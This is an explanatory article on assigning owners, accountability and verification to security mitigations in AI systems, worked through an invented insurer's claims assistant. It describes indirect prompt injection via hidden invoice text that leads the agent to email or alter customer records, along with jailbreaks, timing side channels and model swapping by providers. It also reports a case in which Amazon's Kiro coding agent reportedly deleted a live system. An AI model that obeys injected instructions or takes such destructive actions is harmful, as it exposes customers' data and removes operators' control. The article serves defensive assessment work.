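# Who owns each mitigation in an AI security assessment

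## What an AI security assessment covers and what it means to own a mitigation

An AI security assessment examines an AI system that an organisation uses or is about to use. The assessor lists the ways someone could attack or abuse the system, the measures against each of them, and the party that has to carry out each measure. Naming that party can be hard because several companies are usually involved in one AI system, and none of them controls all of it.

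"AI system" here means the model together with the application, platform, data, devices and people around it. A language model on its own only produces text, and it can't open a mailbox or move money until someone connects it to software that can. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis of the Act, notes that once a company builds a model into a high-risk system and puts that system on the market, the Act's focus moves from protecting the model to whether the whole system can withstand manipulation.

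### An insurer's claims assistant

In an invented but ordinary case, an insurer's staff handle claims with an AI assistant that they open on their laptops. The assistant reads the documents that customers send in, such as repair invoices and medical letters. It has tools to look up customer records, send email and propose payments, which a claims handler must approve. A software firm wrote the application for the insurer under contract, and the application sends text to a language model that a second company trained and a third company hosts in its cloud.

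An assessor can sort all this into four layers.

| Layer | What it holds in the claims assistant | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained language model and its weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) | Model developer |
| Application | The prompts, the retrieval of documents, the tool connections and the code around the model | Application developer (the software firm) |
| Platform | The servers that run the model and the interfaces that lead to it | Platform operator (the cloud company) |
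| Enterprise | Customer records, staff accounts, laptops, the rules for approving payments | Deploying organisation (the insurer) |

The fifth party, the supplier, has no layer of its own. A supplier is anyone who provides a component that the others use, such as the software package that extracts text from customers' PDF files. The software firm probably did not write that package.

One company can hold several of these roles. If the insurer's own programmers had written the assistant, the insurer would also be the application developer, and some model developers also host their models. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the security of hosted models, instead uses five layers and adds the resellers and gateways that pass traffic between an application and a model provider. These matter because an insurer that buys through a reseller cannot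 verify which model is answering unless someone supplies an extra way to check.

### Threats, agents and two kinds of attack

A threat is a way someone could harm the system or use it to cause harm. A mitigation is any measure that makes a threat less likely or less harmful. Security staff often call this a "control."

The claims assistant is an agent, meaning a model that has tools and takes several steps towards a goal. To look something up in the customer database, the model produces text requesting the lookup. The model has no direct access to the database, so separate software, called the harness, carries out the lookup and passes the result back to the model, which then produces its next request.

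Suppose a customer sends in a repair invoice with a hidden instruction, in white text on the white page, to look up another policyholder and email her file to a given address. The application copies the whole invoice into the model's input. The model may well produce the two requests, and the harness will carry them out. This is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Security researchers call it indirect when the text arrives in a document, web page or tool result, and direct when the attacker types it in. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses this distinction in its terminology, and MeriTalk, summarising NIST (2025), traces such attacks to the lack of separation between data and instructions. Zhou and colleagues explain that the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the invoice all reach the model as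 tokens (fragments of text) in a single sequence, and nothing in current models enforces a difference in rank between them.

A jailbreak is user input that makes a model break its own rules. For example, a claims handler might get the assistant to write a false medical report by presenting the request as a scene from a novel. The user is the attacker in this case, whereas in the invoice example the user is as much a victim as the policyholder.

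The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), whose lists of common software risks many companies use as a starting point, ranks prompt injection first in its 2026 list for language-model applications, SC Media reports. The ranking partly reflects practitioners' concern. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP found more concern about prompt injection than the recorded incidents would suggest, while concern about leaks of sensitive information closely matched the incidents. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, rights or freedom than its task requires, rose from sixth place to third.

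### Owner, accountable party and verifier

One mitigation for the invoice attack is a rule that the assistant may send email only to addresses already on the claim file. The owner of a mitigation is the party that can put it in place and change it. Here the owner is the software firm, because its programmers write the rule into the code and only they can alter it. The insurer is the accountable party because it chose to let software write to its customers, and its managers have agreed to answer for whether the rule works. A testing company, the verifier, then submits invoices with planted instructions and watches where the emails go.

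Ownership is a matter of fact, which an assessor can usually settle by finding out who holds the source code or the administrator's password, but the parties decide accountability by agreement, and sensible people assign it differently. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry body called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), makes the application developer accountable for an application's safety systems, whereas the insurer in this example took that on itself. Either arrangement can work. The framework's more useful principle is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party, because two parties who share a duty can each assume the other is doing it. Assessors record these names, with the evidence for each measure, in a table called an ownership register.

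The verifier should preferably be someone other than the owner. The Cloud Security Alliance, another industry body, advises application providers to have an independent assessment at least once a year and after any significant change, with a check on the assessors' qualifications and independence. Microsoft recommends that different people within a company develop models, review their security and operate them. However, an outside tester who cannot see the code or the weights can report only what the system did on the inputs they tried.

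Even a rule that passes every test leaves some risk, and the risk that remains after the mitigations is called the residual risk. In the invoice attack, the attacker is a customer with a claim of his own, so his email address is on the claim file and the rule will let the assistant send him another policyholder's records. A named person, not a department, has to accept the residual risk, so that someone can explain the decision a year later. In this case that might be the insurer's head of claims.

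None of the three roles is the same as legal liability, which courts and statutes determine by their own tests. CoSAI recounts a case in which an airline's chatbot made a customer a promise that contradicted the airline's bereavement policy, and a Canadian court held the airline responsible and made it pay $812.02. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI systems with offensive uses, notes that under the EU's AI Act a company that puts its name on a high-risk system legally becomes its provider. If the claims assistant counted as high-risk and the insurer put its own name on it, the insurer would take on a provider's duties even though it could not change the code. An ownership register is useful evidence in a dispute but does not determine the outcome.

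### The cloud industry's shared responsibility model

The idea of dividing security between companies comes from cloud computing. When organisations first moved their software to rented servers, there was confusion about whether the cloud company or its customer was responsible for a breach, according to Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026). The industry came to hold both responsible, under what it called the shared responsibility model. In AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, Amazon's cloud division is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, the hardware and the software that runs its services. Customers are responsible for security "in" the cloud, meaning what they put there and how they configure it.

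How responsibility is split between provider and customer depends on what the customer rents. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) sorts services by how much the customer controls. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents computing power and storage and controls everything from the operating system upwards. Amazon EC2 rents out virtual machines this way, and its customers must install their own security updates and configure the firewall that AWS provides. With platform as a service, the customer runs its own application but doesn't control the operating system beneath it. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* gives the example of Azure AI Foundry, its service for building applications on hosted models. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished application and controls at most a few settings, as with Microsoft 365 Copilot,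 the assistant in Microsoft's office programs.

The claims assistant belongs to the middle type. The cloud company runs the model and the servers, and the software firm's application runs on top of them. If the insurer had bought Copilot instead, Microsoft would also run the application, and the insurer would have fewer things to secure. But Microsoft lists four responsibilities that stay with the customer under every arrangement: its data, its accounts and access rights, its endpoints (the laptops and phones that staff use) and its configuration choices.

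Published lists of who owns which mitigation sometimes disagree. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, assigns multifactor authentication, the second check at login, to the cloud provider under both platform and software as a service. Microsoft assigns authentication to the customer in all cases. Each is half right, because the provider builds and runs the login check and the customer decides whether its staff must use it. An assessor who copies either version into a register with one name per line will leave out the other half. Security staff call this a hybrid control, meaning that the customer inherits part of it from a provider and does the rest, and it is safest to record it as two entries. AWS divides security updates in the same way. Its engineers patch the infrastructure, and customers patch their own operating systems and applications.

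The provider and the customer also divide the work of checking controls. AWS expects customers to use its documentation when they evaluate controls themselves, and ISACA advises them to read outside auditors' reports to learn which controls they inherit and which they have to add. Customers cannot inspect the data centre themselves, so an auditor's report is about the best evidence they can get of its physical security.

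The cloud model was designed for two parties, a provider and a customer, but the claims assistant involves five. The company that trained the AI model may have no contract with the insurer. Several organizations have since published AI versions of the cloud model that add the missing parties.

### Blaming the model for a database account

Suppose the hidden line in the invoice is an instruction for the assistant to replace the bank details on a customer's record. The lookup tool passes on database commands that the model writes, and it needs only read access. But the insurer's database team gave the tool's account permission to change and delete records too. The model writes the command, the harness sends it, and the database executes it.

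Recording this as "model vulnerable to prompt injection, owner: model developer" is accurate but omits the measure that would have prevented the loss. CoSAI, in a worked example about a chatbot that exposes personal data, holds the model provider accountable for the base model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses. But with a read-only account, the database would have rejected the command whatever the model wrote, and the insurer could have made that change without asking anyone's permission. Excessive database permissions are a common enough fault that OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* uses them as an example, describing a tool that is meant to read data but connects with an identity that can also update, insert and delete.

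Something close to this happened at Amazon in December 2025, though the parties still dispute the account. *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, in The Decoder, summarizes a Financial Times report of a 13-hour outage after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes without oversight. Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions. According to The Stack, Amazon told the Financial Times that an engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected".

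Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an obvious interest in blaming a setting. But the two accounts agree about the permissions, and the safeguard Amazon singles out, compulsory peer review for access to live systems, restricts access. The tool may also be at fault. If the Financial Times's sources are right, the agent responded to a routine problem by deleting a live system, and a careful assessor would list that separately, with a different owner.

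### Crediting the insurer with the model's training

The opposite mistake is to credit the insurer with a mitigation it does not own. Its assessment might list "the model is trained to ignore instructions in documents" among the insurer's own mitigations. Some model developers train for this. In one method, the instruction hierarchy, the developer trains the model to put the application's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything a tool returns. But the insurer did not do the training and cannot repeat it. It also cannot look inside the model to see how well the training worked, or whether it survived the latest update.

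Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 published defences and found that customers could put 20 in place without the provider's cooperation. Eight of the 50 harden the model itself, and seven of those need the involvement of the party that trains it. CoSAI's table for model safety and security systems lists the deploying organisation as "Not Involved". MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, says in its *SAFEAI Full Report* that most organisations will acquire their models from others, with little or no means of determining the risks of running them.

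Application developers make a similar error. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that they often hand security over to the model through ambiguous prompts, or to end users who cannot fully judge the risk. The software firm may well have written "never disclose another customer's data" at the top of the assistant's prompt. The firm owns that sentence and can reword it, but whether the model follows it depends on training that someone else did.

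The insurer can choose between models, ask their developers for test results, and try each new version on planted invoices before staff use it. It can also make the database account read-only, which is a compensating control, a measure that one party adds because another cannot or will not fix the cause. The register should still list the trained-in resistance under the model developer's name, but the person at the insurer who agreed to accept the risk that it fails owns that risk.

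## Mapping threats to the whole system

An assessor who works from a list of known attacks on language models will mostly find weaknesses in the model. Mapping the whole system first corrects for this. Security staff call this threat modelling, and for an AI system it has five steps.

1. List the components, the data that flows between them and the party that runs each one.
2. Draw the trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass between parties that should not fully trust each other.
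3. At each boundary, ask what an attacker could send, read or change.
4. Write each threat as an attack path, the sequence of steps from the attacker's entry to the harm.
5. Mark every point where a measure could break the path.

### Components, data flows and parties

The easiest way to make the list is to follow one document. A customer uploads a repair invoice to the insurer's website as a PDF. The software firm's application passes it to a package that extracts the text, then builds a prompt from its own instructions, the claims handler's question and the invoice. It sends the prompt to the cloud company, which runs the model and returns the reply. If the reply contains a request for a lookup, the harness queries the insurer's customer database and adds the result to the next prompt. Finally, the harness sends an email through the insurer's mail server, or a proposed payment appears on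 the handler's laptop.

The map includes each of these transfers and the party at either end. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* recommends mapping the real architecture, including how the application builds prompts, what outside data it takes in and where a person approves something, because failures often occur where components join. If the software firm has added a translation service for foreign invoices since the contract was signed, another company now receives customers' medical letters, and the contract's diagram won't show it.

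The map also needs to show the assets, the things worth protecting. Microsoft counts the correctness of answers and users' trust among them. If a forged invoice leads the assistant to describe a car with a scratched door as a write-off, the insurer can lose money even if no records leak.

### Trust boundaries in a hosted AI service

An assessment can map the system around the model using the five layers defined by Zhou and colleagues, which run from the provider's assets to the user. Model supply covers the training data, the models and any customised versions. The inference runtime is the software that runs the model for many customers at once. The interface checks callers, enforces limits and handles billing. In context assembly, the application builds the prompt. Output and downstream use covers the answers people read and the actions that tools carry out. With a public service, the provider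 runs the first three layers and the application developer runs context assembly.

They draw five trust boundaries between the parties to such a service and define six kinds of attacker by the access each has.

| Boundary | Attacker | Example in the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Between callers and the interface | Query-only user, who can send text and read replies; customisation user, who can upload data to retrain the model | Someone with the software firm's cloud account uploads examples that weaken the model's refusals |
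| Between customers who share the servers | Side-channel observer, who sees timing or traffic but no content | Another of the cloud company's customers works out part of the assistant's prompt from response times |
| Inside the prompt | Content injector, who controls a document, web page, email or tool result; also the query-only user | A customer hides an instruction in an invoice |
| Between customer and provider | Provider or intermediary, who sees every prompt and chooses what to run | A reseller answers with a cheaper model than the one the insurer pays for |
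| Between the provider and its suppliers | Supply-chain attacker, who controls training data, model files or software | Someone plants a hidden trigger in data that the model developer buys |

One person can be several of these attackers at once. A dishonest programmer at the software firm could retrain the model and also control the documents it retrieves.

Researchers have found problems at the boundaries between customers and around the provider, though both look remote from an insurer's concerns. Many providers store the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same words, so the second reply starts sooner. If customers share these stored results, an attacker can guess how another customer's prompt begins and time the replies to learn which guess was right. Gu and colleagues, whose audit Zhou and colleagues cite, detected this kind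 of caching at eight of 17 commercial providers in late 2024, and seven of the eight shared the stored results between users. Gao and colleagues tested 31 hosted copies of Meta's Llama models in mid-2024 and found that 11 gave outputs that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. A provider that compresses a model to save memory could cause such a difference without meaning to deceive anyone. Both audits are about two years old, and the providers may have changed their practice since.

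None of the scheme's five boundaries separates the harness from the customer's own database and mail server, because Zhou and colleagues studied the hosted service and left general cloud security aside. This gap matters to an insurer because the records are in the database. An assessor should add a boundary between the harness and those systems, and another between the staff laptops and the application.

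An attacker can also combine attacks on several boundaries. Zhou and colleagues sketch an application that calls a model through an intermediary. A web page plants instructions in the prompt, and the agent sends its context to the attacker. Another customer on the same servers recovers the developer's instructions from timing, and the intermediary swaps the model and overstates the bill. Only seven of the 120 studies Zhou and colleagues reviewed span more than one layer, and none tests how defences at different layers work together.

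### The boundary inside the prompt

An enforcement point is a place where software checks a request against a rule and can refuse it, however the request is worded. The insurer's database has one, since it rejects any command the account isn't authorized to give. The cloud company's interface does too, since it rejects callers without a valid key.

Zhou and colleagues find that current models have no enforcement point inside the prompt. The boundaries there separate the developer's instructions, the user's input and third-party content such as the invoice, in descending order of rank. A handler who talks the assistant out of its rules crosses the line between the first two, and a customer who hides an instruction in an invoice crosses the line between instructions and data. But all three kinds of text reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and no separate program checks whether text in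 the invoice should be treated as instructions.

Model developers can put reserved markers around the data and train the model to ignore instructions between them. This makes the attack harder, but how the model ranks the text is still learned. Zhou and colleagues class the protection as empirical, meaning it rests on test results. A filter in front of the model has a similar weakness if it is also a language model, because an attacker can write one text that deceives both.

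Developers can enforce the boundary outside the model instead. In a design called CaMeL, one model receives only the trusted request, here the handler's, and writes a short program of steps. A second model reads the invoice but cannot choose tools, so the hidden line cannot add a step to the program. But the assistant can no longer handle a request such as "read this letter and do whatever it asks", because the next step has to depend on untrusted text.

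Mitigations can make the boundary inside an ordinary assistant's prompt harder to cross, but they cannot close it. The assessor should therefore assume that some documents will get through and look for a later point in the path where software can block the attack.

### The SAFE-AI matrix

A map shows where an attacker could act, but not which attacks to consider there. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a matrix built for the security procedures that US federal agencies follow. Each row is a threat, and the columns are four system elements: environment, AI platform, AI model and AI data. Most cells list controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue for federal systems. Each row also gives the concern, the residual risk and a related entry in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI.

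In the row for "loss of models", the concern is that an attacker destroys or corrupts the model.

| System element | What it covers | Controls for "loss of models" |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Infrastructure, network, computing power, storage | Access enforcement (AC-3), least privilege (AC-6), least functionality (CM-7), out-of-band channels (SC-37) |
| AI platform | Application software, AI software, operating system | AC-3, separation of duties (AC-5), AC-6, event logging (AU-2), access restrictions for change (CM-5) |
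| AI model | The model and its algorithms | AC-3, AC-5, AC-6, AU-2, content of audit records (AU-3), CM-5, CM-7, fail in known state (SC-24), tainting (SI-20) |
| AI data | Data for training and tuning | AC-6 |

Least privilege, the rule that an account gets only the rights its task requires, appears in all four cells but requires different work in each. For the environment, it limits who can log in to the servers, and for the model, it limits who can overwrite the weights. Kressel and colleagues identify write access as the main thing to control. The residual risks they name are undetected tampering and insiders, whom access rules do not stop because they already have access.

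The insurer can carry out almost none of the mitigations in this row because another company holds the weights, but it can still use the row as a list of questions to ask that company.

The matrix is weaker on the invoice attack. It covers prompt attacks in a row called "insecure deserialization", an older term for software that runs code hidden in data it loads. The controls there are input validation and protection against overload, and nothing in the row limits what the system may do after an attack succeeds. Another row, on unauthorised access to the environment and platform, also describes injected instructions and does include least privilege, but an assessor who stops at the first row would miss it. The framework, which dates from April 2025, defines AI data as material for training and tuning, so it has no obvious place for the customer records that an agent looks up while it works.

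### The ATLAS and OWASP lists

MITRE organises ATLAS by tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting in or taking data out, and by techniques for achieving them. In the edition that Kressel and colleagues reproduce, the invoice attack would begin with "LLM Prompt Injection" and end with "LLM Data Leakage".

The catalogue grows quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques for version 5.0.0 in autumn 2025, and *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI that cites MITRE's change log, lists 84 for November. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one joint project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, with wider coverage of agents, and that MITRE now issues a release every month. An assessment should therefore record which version it used. MITRE also grades techniques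 by the evidence behind them, so an assessor can separate attacks that have worked only in a laboratory from better-established ones.

ATLAS complements ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. The insurer needs both, because a thief with a handler's stolen password can open customer records without attacking the model. The division between them is blurring. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes version 20 of ATT&CK, from October 2026, which adds techniques that focus on AI or use it.

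OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications is shorter and ranks its entries. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, describes the ranking method. OWASP's contributors collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them. They gave three-quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one-quarter to the incidents. On the incidents alone, prompt injection would have fallen out of the top ten. The contributors attribute this to companies' defensive efforts, which is plausible. Under-reporting could also explain it, because vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in published software, and an insurer whose assistant emailed out a record would have little reason to file an entry.

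Misinformation shows the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom among practitioners but near the top in the incidents. It often involves no attacker, so a map of only attack paths will leave it out. The insurer should add a path that begins with the assistant misreading an honest invoice.

The 2026 list treats the model as a component. For models that act, OWASP has a separate list from December 2025, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce. Its ten entries are:

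- goal hijack
- tool misuse
- identity and privilege abuse
- supply chain vulnerabilities
- unexpected code execution
- memory and context poisoning
- insecure communication between agents
- cascading failures
- exploitation of human trust
- rogue agents

The claims assistant needs both lists. If it keeps notes from one claim to the next, an attacker can plant a line in January that takes effect in March, which is memory poisoning. Exploitation of human trust applies to the handler who approves payments after reading the assistant's own explanation of them. The insurer runs only one agent, so it can leave out communication between agents. The evidence for the entries is uneven, as Sotiropoulos and colleagues name a case for six of them but none for identity abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or human trust.

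Attacks by the provider are the main omission. Zhou and colleagues compared ATLAS, OWASP's 2025 list and five other sets of standards and laws, and found that none requires a way for customers to check which model answered them or how many tokens they used. No entry title on the 2026 list mentions this either. A general list also can't include what the insurer's own database account is allowed to do, so the assessor still has to write out the paths.

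### An attack path through the claims assistant

In the invoice attack, a customer wants another policyholder's file sent to his own address. The attack path has four steps. The table below uses invented figures to show the method.

| Step | Where a measure could break the path | Chance that the attack gets past (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice enters the prompt | A filter on incoming documents | 20% |
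| The model follows the hidden instruction | Training against prompt injection | 5% |
| The database returns another customer's record | The permissions of the assistant's account | 10% |
| The harness emails the record to him | The rule on addresses, or a handler's approval of each email | 100% |

The last figure is 100% because the rule allows email to the claimant himself, and in this version nobody approves emails. An account either has a right or lacks it, but the permission figure is between 0% and 100% because the assistant's account can open a second customer's record only in claims that involve two of the insurer's customers, such as a collision between them. These make up a tenth of all claims.

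If the measures fail independently of each other, the chance that one attempt succeeds is the product of the figures:

0.20 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Attackers can retry an attack that succeeds only 0.1% of the time. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

Suppose the attacker adapts, rewriting the hidden text until the filter misses it 90% of the time and the model obeys it half the time. Each attempt then has a 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.10, or 4.5%, chance of success, and he has an even chance of at least one success within about 15 attempts. Nasr and colleagues, whom Zhou and colleagues cite, used adaptive attacks to get past all twelve defences they tested, most of them more than 90% of the time.

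By contrast, if the account has permission to open only the record of the customer whose claim is on the screen, the third figure becomes zero, and so does the product, however good the text is. Handlers would have to look up the other driver themselves in two-customer claims, which is a real drawback, though probably a modest one. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded its list for language-model applications, also gives the general advice to assume that AI will sometimes be fooled and to put enforceable controls around what it can access.

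The zero applies only to this path. The customer could still try to change bank details or inflate his own claim, and someone could widen the permission again next year.

Several attack paths often share a step, so blocking that step breaks all of them. For example, a handler who jailbreaks the assistant and a supplier who tampers with the text-extraction package would both need the assistant's account to reach other customers' records. MITRE (2026) applied this idea to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight. The researchers mapped attacks on the agent to ATLAS, drew them as a flow and identified the chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on.

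### Why independence is rarely safe to assume

Multiplying the figures assumes that the filter does no worse on documents that deceive the model than on others. Often it does much worse, because a hidden instruction that reads like ordinary business correspondence can get past the filter and deceive the model. In the extreme case, the filter misses every document that the model would obey. Every figure in the table stays the same, including the filter's 20% overall miss rate, but the chance of success per attempt rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 63% to more than 99%.

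An attacker can also raise the permission figure. Once he learns how the rule works, he will file a claim for a collision with another of the insurer's customers, which increases it from 10% to 100%. Combined with the adapted text, this gives him a 45% chance per attempt of getting that customer's record.

Attempts also depend on one another. If the filter catches a document, a thousand copies of it may all fail. But the attacker learns from one success which wording works, and his next attempts will succeed far more often than average. The dependence can also help the insurer, if someone notices the tenth strange invoice and closes the account.

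The product is therefore a poor estimate of risk, although it shows which measure is worth strengthening. A better estimate comes from testing the whole path, by submitting planted invoices to a copy of the system and counting the emails that go out. If no email goes out in 300 varied attempts, the tester can be about 95% confident that the success rate for documents of that kind is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success, and even that is weak evidence about an attacker who writes better documents than the tester did.

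## Assigning an owner to each mitigation

The invoice attack has four steps, and no single company can block all of them. To find out who has to do what, an assessor asks the same questions of every mitigation on the list:

1. Who can change the component?
2. Who can see whether the mitigation works?
3. Whom does a contract or a law oblige to provide it?

The owner is whoever can change the component. Anyone who can see whether the mitigation works is a candidate for verifier. The accountable party is usually the one with a duty under a contract or law, unless the companies agree on someone else. If two companies each control part of a mitigation, the assessor splits it and assigns the three roles separately for each part.

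Medical letters from claimants pass through the cloud company's servers inside the prompts, and the insurer doesn't want the cloud company to keep them. Suppose the assessor records this as a single mitigation, "cloud company does not keep prompts."

### Who can change the component

The assessor should ask which person would make the change and which system that person would log in to. Job titles and contracts are poor guides to this. In the medical letters case, the cloud company's engineers run the software that deletes prompts. But if that software deletes prompts only for accounts in a no-retention mode, and the software firm holds the account, then the cloud company and the software firm both own the mitigation, and the insurer does not.

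OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, part of a guide separate from its ranked lists, by default makes the organisation that builds and deploys the system responsible for each threat. Responsibility moves to others only for the parts they build or host. This default is useful because it gives every threat a named owner.

Sometimes two parties could each mitigate the same threat. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the model developer should own some of these mitigations because that is more efficient. For example, stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data works more reliably inside the model than through overlapping safeguards that every application developer has to build. That is a good reason to ask the model developer first, but it doesn't help an insurer whose model developer hasn't done the work.

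### Who can see whether it works

The party that can change a component is often not the only one that can check it, but sometimes it is. The insurer's security team can see that the account is in no-retention mode, but only the cloud company, or an auditor it lets in, can observe whether the servers then delete the letters.

*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes how this gap arises. It identifies three formal handoffs: from the people who prepare the data to the people who build the model, from the builders to the outside world when the provider releases the model, and from the provider to the deployer. In the last handoff, the deployer takes on the main accountability, although it typically cannot see the decisions that the earlier groups made. Documents are supposed to fill the gap, and an assessor can ask for them by name. They include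 records of where the data came from and the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. But OWASP warns that model providers are typically not very open about their security measures.

"Nobody outside the cloud company" is therefore a legitimate answer to the question, and the assessor should write it down because it means the insurer is relying on a promise.

### Whom a contract or law obliges

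*Regulating AI Agents* explains that the AI Act distinguishes providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems and deployers. For the claims assistant, these would be the model developer, the software firm and the insurer, unless the insurer puts its own name on a high-risk system. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* finds that the Act places comparatively light duties, mostly about information, on companies that build on someone else's general-purpose model. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further. A manufacturer that builds a component, even a free one, into its product must exercise due diligence over it and is responsible for the security of the finished product. If that act covers the assistant, the software firm cannot excuse a flaw in the PDF package on the grounds that someone else wrote it.

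Contracts add duties, but only between the parties that signed them. The insurer's contract is with the software firm, and the software firm's is with the cloud company. If the cloud company keeps a medical letter, the insurer may have to complain to the software firm, which has to complain to the cloud company.

Where neither a contract nor a law assigns a mitigation, people disagree about who should be responsible for it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent argues that the deployer should be primarily responsible for privacy and security, because it decides what the system is for, has the only direct and continuing relationship with users, and chooses the vendors and their terms, including modes in which the vendor retains no data. This is one person's view, drawn from experience on the deployer's side, and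 another respondent would place more responsibility on those who set the rules for terms and conditions. But the deployer does control the measures the first respondent lists, and that supports the argument more than the respondent's job does.

An older edition of OWASP's guide makes the model supplier responsible for unwanted content in the training data, such as poisoned or confidential material. The current edition makes the supplier "responsible, but not accountable per se", and advises customers to check licences, warranties and contracts or else accept the risk. The current edition is more realistic, because if poisoned training data leads the assistant to mishandle a claim, the policyholder will complain to the insurer.

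### Splitting a shared mitigation

The two owners of "cloud company does not keep prompts" become two entries:

- The cloud company deletes prompts from accounts in no-retention mode.
- The software firm keeps the assistant's account in that mode.

Each part now has one owner, who is accountable for it. A part is small enough when one party can carry it out alone and one test can show that it has failed, and splitting it further only makes the register longer.

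Kressel and colleagues note that security controls on AI services are typically hybrid, like the login check in the cloud model. They advise assessors who are allocating and documenting the controls to determine exactly which parts the customer inherits and which it must carry out.

The term comes from US government practice. In NIST's glossary entry *hybrid control*, the inherited part is a common control, which several systems share. Different people check this part and the customer's part. Under NIST's *control inheritance* entry, other people develop, implement, assess, authorise and monitor an inherited control, and the system that benefits receives the protection.

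The cloud company's deletion software and the retention setting on the software firm's account need separate entries. Suppose the register has one entry, "prompts not kept," and the evidence is an auditor's report on the cloud company. The report may be sound, but the auditor examined only the deletion software. A programmer could have switched the account back to normal retention last month to investigate a fault. With separate entries, the evidence cell for the account setting is empty, and someone will ask about it.

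Inheritance also happens within a company, since NIST's definition covers providers both inside and outside the organisation. The claims department inherits the staff login from the insurer's IT department. It should ask IT for evidence just as it would ask the cloud company, because people easily trust colleagues without checking.

### Which published defences a customer can deploy

The research literature describes many defences that the insurer cannot install. Of the 50 that Zhou and colleagues evaluated, customers can deploy 20 on their own, and the other 30 need the provider's involvement.

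The 20 break down as follows.

| What the customer does | Number of defences |
|---|---|
| Checks or alters text going into or out of the model | 7 |
| Removes or disguises sensitive text before sending it | 5 |
| Restricts what the application does with untrusted text | 4 |
| Combines answers so that no single private example shows in the result | 2 |
| Trains a model of its own for one narrow task | 1 |
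| Tests statistically whether the service runs the expected model | 1 |

"Customer" here means the application developer or the user. For the claims assistant, the software firm would be responsible for most of these defences, so the insurer could not implement all 20 itself.

Defences against a dishonest or careless provider are the hardest to obtain. Ten of the 50 use cryptography or special hardware for this purpose, and a customer can't adopt any of them without the provider's cooperation. Eight are protocols that let the provider run the model on text it can't read. Another produces a mathematical proof that the provider ran the model correctly, and the last is a graphics processor that shields its work from the company that operates it.

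Even a willing provider would struggle to use the protocols. Researchers have demonstrated only two of the eight on models with at least seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and one of those two took about five minutes to produce each token. The shielded processors are much more practical because they slow most requests by less than 7%, but the provider has to switch the protection on and give customers a way to confirm it. The insurer should ask about both before it signs a contract.

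The count depends on how Zhou and colleagues chose and coded the studies. They searched four databases for work up to June 2026, which returned 2,316 records. After removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, and following references in both directions, they kept 120 studies, of which 50 propose defences. One author coded every study, and a second independently coded a random 30. Their agreement ranged from 0.71 to 0.94 depending on the question, measured by Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Whether a customer could deploy the defence alone was one of the two questions with the lowest agreement, so a few of the 50 could be classified differently.

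According to the study, its collection of papers is not exhaustive and its percentages describe only those papers. It includes only a representative sample of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, because there were so many. Customers can deploy 12 of the 20 defences in that group and 8 of the other 30. A complete collection would contain more defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, so customers can probably deploy more than 40% of all published defences. The study also leaves out general cloud security, so its 50 defences do not include the read-only database account.

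### Naming a verifier and recording evidence

Evidence is something a second person could reread or repeat, with a date and the version of the component it applies to. For example, a set of 200 planted invoices, with the number that got through on 3 September, counts as evidence, but a note that the software firm "confirmed" its filter works does not.

A published paper on a defence doesn't show that the insurer's copy of it works. Zhou and colleagues found that developers had evaluated only 15 of the 50 defences on a service in commercial use. Of the 20 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, five came with a full test against attackers who adapt to the defence. The published results may hold for the claims assistant, but someone has to test the defence on the assistant to find out.

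The verifier needs enough access to detect when the mitigation fails. An auditor who sees just the software firm's written policy can confirm only that the policy exists. For the no-retention mode, the insurer's security team needs permission to read the account's settings. The software firm should grant that permission in the contract, because it will have little reason to do so later.

### When the owner cannot or will not act

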